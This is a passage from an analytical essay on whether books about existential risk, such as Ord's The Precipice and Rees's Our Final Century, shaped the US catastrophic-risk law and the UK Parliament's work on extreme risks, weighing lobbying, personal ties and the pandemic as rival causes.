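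The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2022) justified the bill by citing *Global Trends 2040*, a forecast by the National Intelligence Council, and a 2021 report from the Global Challenges Foundation, the Swedish charity that had published Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's estimates in 2015. The committee's report on the bill mentioned no popular book. In a press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, Portman said that COVID-19 had shown there were "deadly risks over the horizon" for which the country was not prepared. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* can hardly have inspired the bill, because it came out almost eight weeks after the senators introduced it.

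Lobbying is a more plausible route, though the evidence for it is thin. The Federation of American Scientists, founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, supported the bill in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*. The advocacy group Humanity Forward wrote that it was "exploring work" to get Congress to address global catastrophic risk. Neither statement shows who first suggested the bill to the senators or wrote its first draft. A book could still have influenced the bill indirectly, even though the committee's report mentions none, because a private meeting with a Senate aide might leave no public record.

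The bill changed on its way through Congress. The senators originally wanted a committee drawn from departments across the government. In October, according to the Congressional Record (2022), the bill reappeared in a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, as part of a larger package on homeland security. President Joe Biden signed the defence bill in December. The final law made the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency responsible for assessing the risks, and required a new report to Congress every ten years.

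The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the first assessment for the department in October 2024. It covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. The law produced at least one government-funded study of the dangers that Ord and others had written about. But Congress would have had strong reasons to pass a similar law even without *The Precipice*, since the pandemic had just killed more than a million Americans.

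### Extreme risks in the British Parliament

The evidence of personal connections is better for Britain. In June 2021, Ord and two staff members of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), which quoted the one-in-six estimate from *The Precipice*. Unlike Johnson, they concentrated on biosecurity and AI, arguing that climate change and nuclear security already received much more attention from policymakers. Their proposals included a Chief Risk Officer for the government, screening of all synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, and £35 million a year of computing power for AI safety and other socially useful research.

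Ord and colleagues also welcomed the government's recent review of defence and foreign policy, which had promised a national resilience strategy and attention to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats". *Future Proof* came out three months after the review, so it cannot have caused either promise. Ord's earlier advice to the Cabinet Office may have contributed, but so may the pandemic, which was then a year old.

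*Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a paper from CSER, the Cambridge centre that Martin Rees helped to found, also quotes Ord's estimate. Both documents show experts presenting the number to officials, but they are not evidence that any minister accepted it.

The House of Lords had appointed a committee on risk assessment in October 2020. Two of its members, Rees and the former defence secretary Des Browne, had ties to CSER, as the centre itself points out. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (House of Lords, 2021) drew on 85 witnesses and 99 pieces of written evidence. The committee concluded that the government's risk assessment system was too secretive and biased against unlikely disasters with severe effects. It wanted independent scrutiny and an annual audit of the government's plans.

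Researchers on existential risk influenced the report. It cites the centre's evidence and, according to CSER, repeats a recommendation by its researcher SJ Beard that planning for future risks should be open to challenge. It also quotes Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher at Ord's institute in Oxford, on how quickly the technology needed to make biological weapons is advancing. Nelson had helped write the biosecurity section of *Future Proof*. One passage is headed "bioterror and bio-error", the same two words Rees had used for his bet almost twenty years earlier.

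This evidence, however, shows the influence of people, and only indirectly that of books. The Lords set up the inquiry during the pandemic, and its members gave COVID-19 as the main reason to act. In the debate on the report, House of Lords (2023), the chair recalled that the government had expected a coronavirus pandemic to cause up to 100 deaths, whereas about 211,000 people had died by then. The committee could have concluded from that mistake, without *The Precipice*, that officials had neglected unlikely disasters.

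Rees would also have been a natural choice for the committee without *Our Final Century*, because he was already a member of the House of Lords and a former president of the Royal Society. The book may still have helped over time, because it made him a leading public voice on these dangers years before he co-founded the Cambridge centre, whose staff gave evidence to the committee.
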